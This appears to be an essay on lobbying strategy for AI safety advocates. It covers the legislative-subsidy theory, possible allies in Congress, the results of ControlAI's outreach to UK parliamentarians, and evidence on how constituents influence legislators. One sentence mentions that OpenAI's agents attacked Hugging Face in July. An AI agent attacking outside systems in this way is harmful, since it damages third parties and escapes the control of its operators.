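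Strong allies and powerful allies are both scarce, so the theory supports a short list. The matching grant is another reason to keep it short, because legislators differ in how readily they will neglect other issues when someone offers to help with this one. Hall and Deardorff think only a lobbyist with a close, recurring relationship could judge that, and a group that meets a hundred members once each has no such relationship.

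In Hall and Deardorff's model, however, the hundredth donated hour does as much good as the first, because each legislator divides her time in fixed proportions. A group that took this literally would give everything to its single best ally. Hall and Deardorff left the question of how a lobbyist should divide a limited budget to later work. In practice, an office has only so many staff who can use the help, a bill needs sponsors in both chambers, and any member can lose her seat or stop caring about the issue. Three to six close relationships seems reasonable for a group with three lobbyists, though no study cited here tests it.

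Which ally a group should approach also depends on what it wants from her. According to Caillaud and Tirole, the keenest supporter is a poor messenger to her colleagues, but on the subsidy account she is the best person to help because she will make the most use of the help. A group can follow both accounts by drafting the bill with its keenest ally and asking a more sceptical ally to study it and take it to her colleagues.

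AI safety groups can do this kind of lobbying even without money. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators regularly give access to think tanks and public interest groups that make no donations and have no large membership to mobilise. The political scientist Jeffrey Berry found that a reputation for accurate research gives citizen groups an advantage over many other Washington lobbies. But technology companies can also subsidise their own allies, and they have far larger staffs and know their own models better. If both sides behave as the theory predicts, they will seldom lobby the same legislators, and the side whose allies get more done will tend to win.

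An ally's interest may also fade. If a bill's chances fall, a legislator with many causes will turn to something more promising, while a group with one cause has to carry on. The group may then need to give her more help to get the same amount of work from her. Safety groups found many offices receptive after the AI incidents of summer 2026, and they should expect to have to give the same offices more help once news coverage declines.

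### When persuasion makes sense

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes need to change minds. They expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote will probably decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. These conditions seldom hold together, because committees and party leaders settle much before any vote. When they do, usually just before a major committee or floor vote, lobbyists should turn to undecided members.

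An AI bill four Republican votes short of ending debate in the Senate would meet the conditions well, but most earlier work, such as writing the bill and getting it through committee, would not. So a group might spend most of a year working with a few allies, then meet with a dozen undecided senators in the two weeks before the vote.

Even when an advocacy group wants to win over undecided members, its allies in the legislature may be better placed to persuade them. A lobbyist can find out which senators are undecided and what worries them, then tell a friendly senator, who talks to them herself. Researchers who compare lobbying contacts with votes will miss this kind of influence, because the lobbyist never met the senators whose votes changed.

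Hall and Deardorff suggest that pressure from constituents could make a firm opponent less active, even if her vote stays the same, because she would not want voters to trace an unpopular result to her. A group that wants this effect has to reach her voters, because another meeting with her staff will not produce it.

### What lobbyists do, and whether it works

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* contains eleven hypotheses and no new data. Hall and Deardorff built the theory to explain patterns that earlier researchers had found, so its fit with those patterns is only weak evidence for it.

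Newmark and Nownes (2023) report in *All of the Above* that lobbyists approach allied, undecided and opposing lawmakers, both in committee and on the floor. This is evidence against the claim that lobbyists avoid opponents, but weaker evidence against the claim that they concentrate on allies. If a lobbyist spends 90% of her time equally on three allies and the other 10% on single visits to ten undecided and opposing members, she has lobbied all three groups, but her effective number of targets is still only about 3.7. To choose between the theories, researchers need data on how lobbyists divide their time as well as whom they approach.

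Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. A group lets researchers choose at random which legislators it approaches, and the researchers compare these members with the rest. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures and found null results. These results are discouraging for a plan built on brief meetings with many members. They aren't surprising on the subsidy account, since members picked at random will include many who don't want to use the help.

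A null result also doesn't rule out a useful effect, because legislatures are small. Suppose researchers split a chamber of 100 into two equal groups, and each member has an even chance of backing a bill. Chance alone will often produce a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups, and only a gap of about 20 would be clearly distinguishable from chance. An experiment of that size would probably fail to detect a campaign that won over one member in ten, even though that would be a great success for a safety group.

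To test the subsidy theory fairly, researchers would instead need to choose half of a group's allies at random, give them several months of help, and then count amendments, hearings, letters and hours of staff time as well as votes. A safety group with a dozen willing offices could try this itself, but a sample that small could again detect only a large effect.

### Finding allies in the new Congress

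The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on November 19, 2026, gives safety groups a list of possible allies. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) names 29 founding members, including the three co-chairs. Twenty-one are Democrats and eight are Republicans, three of them from Utah. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the Republican share notable because the White House firmly opposes regulating AI.

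The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills, connect offices with outside experts, and brief members when a serious AI incident occurs. It also wants to give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. These plans are close to an open request for legislative subsidy, and a group with good technical staff could do much of the work. A single incident briefing would reach many members at once.

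Joining a caucus takes a member almost no effort, though, so it is weak evidence that she will give AI much of her office's time. The work she has already done is better evidence. In September, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who now co-chairs the caucus, led a letter asking House leaders to take up AI oversight bills immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists the letter's ten signatories, six of whom are founding members of the caucus. Two of the other four, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, are Republicans, so a group that looked for Republican allies only in the caucus would have missed them. In November, as Lau and colleagues report, Beyer also released an outline of an AI proposal with Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, who both belong to the caucus.

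Zoe Lofgren of California is the clearest case of an ally with formal power. She is a founding member and is in line to chair the House science committee. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, she names AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities, but warns that politics may make AI harder. She also has other demands on her time, including her committee's planned investigation of the administration's cuts to science. By Hall and Deardorff's reasoning, outside help is most useful when an ally is this busy, provided her staff don't spend the time it saves on other priorities, such as fusion.

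Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, does not appear among the caucus's founders. He and Representative Zoe Lofgren were ex officio co-chairs of the AI commission that House Democrats set up for 2026, according to Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission AI and Innovation* (2025). A group that worked only through the caucus could gain many allies but have no relationship with the committee that has to pass its bill.

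### The dispute over a select panel

Some Democrats want a single new committee to handle AI. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a Senate select committee in letters to both candidates for majority leader, while withholding his endorsement from both. Chris Van Hollen, the challenger, supported the idea and said he thought Congress needed a joint committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* describes less enthusiasm among senators whose committees could lose authority over AI. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

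Van Hollen then lost the leadership vote to Schumer, whose spokeswoman had said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads. This suggests the existing committees will keep much of the work.

A select committee on AI might suit a small advocacy group, because a dozen relationships might cover the people who matter, and its members would presumably spend more time on AI than most legislators do and so could use more help. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that a panel of both chambers is the best route to action on automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. But the committee's value to advocates would depend heavily on the powers Congress gives it. If it could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor, the existing committees would remain in charge of legislation, and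 their chairs might resent the new panel.

Party leaders are making many of the choices about committees informally during the weeks after the election, and National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) expects the formal decisions to appear in the rules package that members adopt in January. Until then, a group can work on material that any chair could use, such as draft bill text and a list of expert witnesses. Little of this work is wasted if the panel is never created, whereas a group that spent months getting to know one likely panel member would lose more of its effort.

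More than 50 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, wrote to Schumer and Jeffries in the week of the election, asking them to keep allies of the large technology companies out of the important chairs. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, they wanted chairs who would support binding rules, oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws, and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. This was concentrated advocacy that took very few resources and targeted two people who control a great deal. It is risky for groups that rely on close working relationships, because a member who believes they tried to deny her a chair may not welcome their help if she gets it.

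### Sponsors from both parties

The former director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington safety group, advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties. The new Democratic majority makes this less necessary in the House. In the Senate, where Democrats still need a few Republican votes, a Republican sponsor may reach colleagues who would not read a Democrat's bill.

Advocates may have to make concessions to win Republican support. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft AI bill together. It would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that it would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act would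 spare stronger state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones, but Obernolte has not agreed to them.

A group can estimate how much it should compromise to gain a Republican sponsor. Suppose a strong bill from Democrats alone has a 5% chance of becoming law, and a weaker bipartisan bill has a 15% chance. The group should prefer the bipartisan bill if it would do more than a third as much good. The comparison changes if the bipartisan bill would override stronger state laws, because passing it could then be worse than passing no bill.

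## What happened when a small group tried to brief every lawmaker?

A group that works only with legislators it knows are friendly will miss those who would help if someone explained the issue. To find them, ControlAI approached everyone. When it began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024, it had no contacts in Parliament, and almost no politician had publicly taken up its cause. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a comparison from May 2026, found only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had already signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

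### The plan and the statement

Under its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI designs policies to stop the development of superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It takes these policies to everyone with a part in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and asks each to take a public position. According to Andrea (2026), the group's founder, governments won't accept the real costs of preventing superintelligence until many officials and voters understand the danger, so awareness has to come first, followed by national bans and an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

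In the UK, ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a four-sentence statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its election manifesto, but more than a year later there was still no bill (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025).

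### From a cold email to action in Parliament

The campaign has five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the early steps from her work as a ControlAI policy adviser. At first she looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow and reached few people. Cold emails worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up with offices that hadn't replied. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

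Two ControlAI staff usually led each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. More than 80% of the parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks such as writing a speech. García Martínez showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, because she thought a warning from the people building AI would carry more weight than one from a campaigner. She also brought opinion polls and press articles, which many parliamentarians asked to keep. An MP typically has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so few offices could have done this reading themselves.

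Once supporters have signed, ControlAI encourages them to speak out. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes 20 public statements on extinction risk to the briefings. In early 2026, the Labour peer Philip Hunt made the kind of argument the group hopes for in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which called on the UK to lead an international pause on the most advanced systems.

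### How many people signed

By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories: 93 in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings over sixteen months, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. At that pace, about ten meetings a month, the team would need more than five years to meet all 650 MPs. Every lawmaker might get an email, but most had not been briefed. Still, if each meeting was with a different person, the effective number of targets was about 160, which is extremely dispersed for a team of three.

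Signatures came more slowly after the first year. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 in December 2025, or about eight a month since the campaign began. The next 25 took about five months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. ControlAI may have reached the most receptive people first, or its staff may have spent more of 2026 on legislation. The July figure may also have been out of date.

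The group has published two conversion rates. García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers her team met signed when clearly asked to. She had briefed more than 70 lawmakers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, about a third of them from devolved legislatures. A year later the rate was about 48.5%. This figure counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting, and excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began.

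The briefings may have improved, but the two rates don't show it. A politician briefed in early May 2025 had only days to sign before García Martínez wrote up her results, while ControlAI could follow up with the same person for another year. If some of the early group signed late, the rate would have risen even if the briefings hadn't changed. Neither rate is a good guide to politicians who ignored the emails, since those who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message.

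At the later rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 probably came by other routes. ControlAI credits five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails its UK subscribers sent to politicians. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature, though the emails took very little staff time.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

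ControlAI has since used the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. That is slightly more per month than three people managed in the UK, perhaps because the UK team was also working on debates and amendments. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Andrea testified, as did several researchers and campaigners from other organisations. A committee hearing requires more of legislators than a signature does, so the hearings may be a better result than anything in the UK at a similar stage.

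Andrea reports that the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in the two months before March 2026, with one staff member in each country. The total across all countries was then 279. In Washington, the group met with 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months according to the May comparison, but five according to the earlier account, so any estimate of its pace there is uncertain.

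By July, Ahmed was describing ControlAI as active in all three countries. In September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the group said it was working with legislators elsewhere on bans like the one it had drafted for the UK. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in Congress. The similarity alone doesn't show that ControlAI's briefings led to their bill.

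### The comparison with eight campaigns

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the UK campaign with eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. The authors, lgonza and a co-author, are not independent, because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They got their data on ControlAI from ControlAI itself and let it comment on a draft. They disclose all of this and publish enough figures for readers to check some of their conclusions.

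Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit national legislators. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. The table shows the other six campaigns' totals divided by their duration and by the authors' estimates of how many people worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Recruited per staff member per year |
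|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (for an EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
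| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI. It is a small, largely volunteer organisation that has campaigned since 2020 for a Climate and Nature Bill. It relies on some 75,000 registered supporters to press their own representatives, rather than briefing politicians itself. It has gained the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers, at about 45 a year. ControlAI is said to have recruited more parliamentarians per staff member, but the staffing estimate for Zero Hour is too vague to support this. If Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament, it did better than ControlAI, and if it had two, it did worse. It also had an easier start, since Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. Although Zero Hour had twice as many supporters as ControlAI in May 2026, its bill still hadn't become law.

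The Big Ask campaign did get the law it wanted. Friends of the Earth launched the campaign in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke to demand binding national targets for greenhouse gas emissions, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a supporting coalition. In all, 412 MPs (64% of the Commons) signed an early day motion, a formal motion that MPs use to show support but the House rarely debates. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

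ControlAI won several times more signatures per staff member than the Big Ask, yet the Big Ask is the only one of the eight campaigns that the authors credit with legislation. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, enough to organize mass pressure and work with Parliament at the same time. The authors accept that the campaigns with the largest results also built public support. They chose campaigns that were well known and fairly successful, so the table can't show how often small campaigns recruit many politicians and then achieve nothing.

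Some campaigns also ask more of politicians than others. Joining a parliamentary group on international development, as Results UK asks, commits a member to almost nothing. The paper rates ControlAI's request as a demanding one because it is public and concerns an unfamiliar risk, and García Martínez recalls hearing at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. But the statement attributes the warning about extinction to other people and demands only what Labour had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign it without opposing her party's programme. Supporting a particular bill, as Zero Hour asks, leaves less room to back out.

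Elections can also remove supporters. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less exposed because its supporters come from several parties and over a third of them are peers, who don't face voters. But Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the May count of supporters, so some of the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures may have since left office.

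### What the signatures led to

Two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk followed in the House of Lords in January 2026, and a Commons committee approved another. On March 18, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the group's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems if there was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious harm to national security or large-scale loss of life. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* explains that data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, but could challenge an order in the High Court. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence.

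Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed the amendment, NC12. Even if all eleven were among the about 46 MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement by May, only about a quarter of the signatories backed the amendment. Some may not have heard about it, but the drop suggests that signing the statement was a much weaker commitment than backing NC12.

The government did not endorse the amendment, and the bill evidently left the Commons without it, because a similar last-resort power had to be proposed again in the Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed it in September. ControlAI names him on its page about its work in Westminster. The government then publicly rejected the idea. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Cabinet Office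 said the UK could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

ControlAI also drafted a complete bill with parliamentary lawyers and, according to its *Campaign Statement*, presented it to Downing Street. On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the group had written. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, which it defines as those able to damage national security by getting around human authorities. It would also create criminal offences, restrict technologies that could lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek an international ban. But it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave November 13 as the date of its second reading,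 the first debate on its principles, and predicted that it would go little further.

Sobel's role suggests that wide outreach is useful mainly for finding a few active allies. A single briefing may be enough to get a signature, but NC12 and the September bill needed much more work with one MP. Hall and Deardorff would call this help a legislative subsidy. ControlAI could not have known in December 2024 which MP would make the most use of its help, and asking widely was one way to find out. But if finding such allies is the main benefit, the number of signatures is a poor measure of success, and the group should spend less time recruiting its 150th supporter than helping its most active ones.

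The government added its own AI measure to the cyber bill in an amendment of October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations to follow. Smith (2026) criticizes the government's plan in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused.

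These powers are closer to what ControlAI wants than the previous law was, but they are weak evidence of its influence. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, which gave ministers a strong reason to act regardless of ControlAI's campaign. Peers had also proposed their own amendments, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* mentions three by Lionel Tarassenko to give statutory powers to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. ControlAI may have made these ideas more familiar in Parliament, but only ministers' private papers could show whether that affected the government's decision.

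By the end of November 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, which was the statement's one concrete demand. When ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, the department then responsible replied that AI was already regulated. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, is more worried. On November 30 he told MPs that the technology was at a tipping point, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But he is planning an international agreement, a "Manchester compact" among the G20 countries in November 2027, rather than the domestic law ControlAI asked for.

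Part of the explanation may be that ControlAI briefed mostly backbench MPs and peers, while the AI industry concentrated on ministers, who largely decide whether the government introduces a bill. Even if all 46 or so MPs on ControlAI's list had rebelled, they could not have forced a bill on a government with a large majority. Backbenchers can make the subject harder to ignore, but that takes time to show up in legislation.

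### Testing the briefings

ControlAI's records can't show how many signatories would have reached the same view without a briefing, especially after a year of alarming news about AI. It could find out by choosing at random which lawmakers to invite first. If 48% of the lawmakers who had a briefing signed within three months, and 5% of those still waiting did, about 20 lawmakers in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

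Finding out which kind of briefing works best is much harder. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and using the rest to try new arguments. Suppose the old pitch persuades 33% of lawmakers and a new one persuades 48%, which is about the difference between ControlAI's two reported rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm if the pitches were equally good, the number needed in each group is

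n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.48 × 0.52 + 0.33 × 0.67] / (0.48 − 0.33)² ≈ 165.

Both groups together would need 330 legislators, about twice as many as ControlAI met in sixteen months. If it had split its 160 meetings evenly between two pitches, it could have reliably detected only a difference in success rates of more than 20 percentage points. A team this small has to choose most of its arguments by judgement, and it should be careful about attributing a higher success rate to its latest change.

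Researchers would learn even less about effects on policy from the same experiment, because they could count signatures from each legislator but would have only one Parliament where a law could pass or fail.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried a similarly broad approach in the US Congress and closed in 2025. Over two years, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and more than 150 aides attended its eight briefings on subjects such as cybersecurity and AI's effects on jobs. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers. Because Congress was unlikely to pass anything so ambitious, the center also drafted narrower bills, including one to protect whistleblowers.

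Three offices accepted the centre's edits to their draft bills. One change gave a safety office more powers, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. Such edits can influence legislation more directly than a signature can, because they change the text that legislators may vote on. But a former employee who has written about the closure concedes that nobody really knows how much the centre achieved.

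The immediate cause of the closure was a lack of money. The centre's former director argues that funders of AI safety work neglect advocacy. He estimates the field employs three AI governance researchers for every advocate, although good proposals don't reach legislators unless someone turns them into bills and explains them. He also estimates that the average congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

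His former colleague agrees about the imbalance but also blames the centre's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Some funders feared that clumsy advocacy would make AI a partisan issue or take up time that legislators would otherwise give to better groups. Both accounts come from people who worked at the centre and wanted donors to spend more on advocacy, so they may understate how much the centre's performance put funders off.

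The two groups' records are hard to compare because the Center for AI Policy mostly met aides, who can't commit their bosses to a position. It also had no single request that produced a running total of supporters. The former employee thinks grant-makers favour groups with quick, visible results, and a growing list of signatories is such a result even if it doesn't lead to a law. ControlAI has less of this advantage in Washington, where it too has mostly met aides.

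## Do lawmakers respond to voters enough for wide public pressure to work?

A group that can't get past a legislator's aides can try grassroots lobbying, which means getting her constituents to contact her. Friends of the Earth, for example, got some 200,000 people to write to MPs about climate change. The value of grassroots lobbying depends on electoral responsiveness, the degree to which elected officials act on what their voters want.

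AI is a difficult case because many people worry about it but far fewer seem to vote on it. Suppose a lawmaker won her last race by 54% to 46%, so she will lose the next one if slightly more than 4% of voters switch to her opponent. If 60% of the district's voters worry about AI and 2% of those would switch over it, she loses 1.2% of the vote and keeps her seat. If only 20% worry but 25% of those would switch, she loses 5% and the seat. An ordinary opinion poll would show more worry in the first case, even though the second is the greater threat to her seat.

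### Why a legislator might listen

Miller and Stokes (1963), in *Constituency Influence in Congress*, interviewed House members and voters in 116 districts after the 1958 election and compared their views with the members' votes. They reasoned that voters can influence policy either by electing someone who already agrees with them or by having a representative who finds out what they think and follows it. The correlation between district opinion and members' votes was about 0.6 on civil rights, 0.3 on social welfare and close to zero on foreign policy. Members also understood their voters' views much better on civil rights than on the other two issues.

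Miller and Stokes had only about a dozen interviews per district, so random error probably made some of these links look weaker than they were. Legislators can also influence voters. Broockman and Butler, in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, found that letters from state legislators moved constituents towards the legislator's position. The 1963 results imply that worry about AI will change few votes in Congress until members can tell what their districts want done about it.

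Mayhew (1974), in *Congress: The Electoral Connection*, assumes that members of Congress care only about re-election. They advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits to their district, and take positions that voters like. Voters reward a position whether or not it changes the law, so members have little reason to do the slow work of passing a bill. An issue that many people worry about but few base their vote on should therefore produce many statements, letters and caucus memberships, but few laws. Congress's record of at least 99 AI bills and one enacted fits this well, though a legislature with so many points where a bill can be blocked might have the same record even if its members were trying hard.

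Arnold (1990), in *The Logic of Congressional Action*, attributes more influence to voters than either of these accounts does. He argues that legislators also worry about opinions their voters don't yet hold but could form if an opponent told them about a vote. The risk to a legislator is greatest when voters can feel a harm, connect it to government action, and see how their own representative voted. A member might support mandatory testing even if nobody has called her about it, because an opponent could use a "no" vote in an advertisement after an AI system caused a blackout.

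The same fear can work against safety rules, since an opponent could blame a "yes" vote for layoffs at a local employer. It has no effect if a chair quietly leaves the bill off the agenda, because there is no vote to publicise. On Arnold's account, a safety group should press for recorded votes and convince legislators that somebody will publicise them, even if most voters aren't thinking about AI yet.

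### Whose opinions predict policy?

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about possible changes in federal policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. Estimated support among middle-income people predicted policy when considered alone, but it predicted almost nothing once they accounted for support among people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of major interest groups. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

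Critics accept the data but dispute what they show about influence. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical method could miss a real effect of ordinary citizens' views. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found only 185 cases where majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way in 53% of them, against 47% for the middle. Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed the wider literature in 2021 and found that results varied widely with the method each study used, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online essay on messaging campaigns.

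The critics have a good case that the affluent don't simply overrule everyone else. But popular changes have a low success rate whether or not the critics are right, and that should worry safety groups more. An AI rule with two-thirds support would still be more likely to fail than to pass. Its chances are probably better if business is divided, as it was in September 2026 when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace.

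### Giving legislators polls from their own districts

Legislators may vote against their constituents' wishes because they don't know what those wishes are. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this during New Mexico's special session in summer 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate, and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

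A later analysis by Alexander Coppock seemed to show that the true effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who got the results influenced others who hadn't. Coppock withdrew this claim in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error. The original result still stands, but there is no good evidence that the information spread to legislators who weren't sent it.

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) tested something similar on a larger scale, with far less success. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to log in to a website showing what their constituents thought about familiar issues such as abortion, gun sales and the minimum wage. Only 11% looked in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at estimating local opinion afterwards.

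An earlier version in Kalla's thesis describes how the first experiment measured this. Some legislators saw figures for their own district, while others saw only regional figures, which should have taught them little. In a later survey, legislators guessed what share of their constituents supported each policy. Their average error was about 18 percentage points with district figures, 16 with regional figures and 18 with none. But only 22% of those who had logged in, fewer than 60 people, answered the survey, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large improvement, of around 40%.

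In New Mexico, legislators received a result about a vote they were about to cast, on a question that was new to most of them, whereas Kalla and Porter asked busy people to visit a website about issues on which their parties had long-settled positions. A safety group with polling on an AI bill should therefore probably send each office one page with the local figure shortly before the vote. This may work better in the next year or two than later, because the parties haven't yet settled their positions on many AI proposals.

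Kalla and Porter suggest that legislators may care more about influential constituents, or about their national party, than about the district as a whole. Correcting politicians' false beliefs may also leave their positions unchanged. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Thal discusses his finding that politicians overestimate constituents' financial struggles but don't change their opinions when corrected.

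### Calls and emails from constituents

A legislator who gets a call from a constituent learns that at least one voter cares enough to phone, which a poll can't show. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes a 2011 experiment conducted with a campaign for a Michigan bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls. A consulting firm then phoned those legislators' constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office.

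*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that state legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Aiming for 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks had no greater effect than aiming for 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few people that a handful of calls is enough. The effect did not detectably differ between parties or between safe and competitive districts, although a single legislature is too small a sample to rule out a difference.

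Bergan had already run an experiment in New Hampshire with the American Cancer Society, which was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. As he explains in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?*, he randomly chose which legislators the group would target with constituents' emails. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, the campaign raised support on the important votes by 20 percentage points with an average of three emails per legislator. The size of the effect is less surprising given that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

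These effects are large for so little effort, and they come from real campaigns, but each experiment covered only one bill in one state. The Michigan bill also drew little other campaigning, apart from some direct lobbying by its supporters and opposition from at least one conservative Christian group. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are more heavily publicised and divide the parties. A federal AI bill would certainly be more heavily publicised, and it may come to divide the parties.

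Members of Congress also get far more messages. About 22% of American adults say they contacted their member in the past year, though Neblo (2025), in testimony to Congress, puts the true figure closer to one in seven. In a district with 600,000 adults, one in seven would be over 1,600 people a week. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that each member received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and receives perhaps 3,000 now. At 3,000 a week, 22 calls over two weeks would be less than 0.4% of what an office receives.

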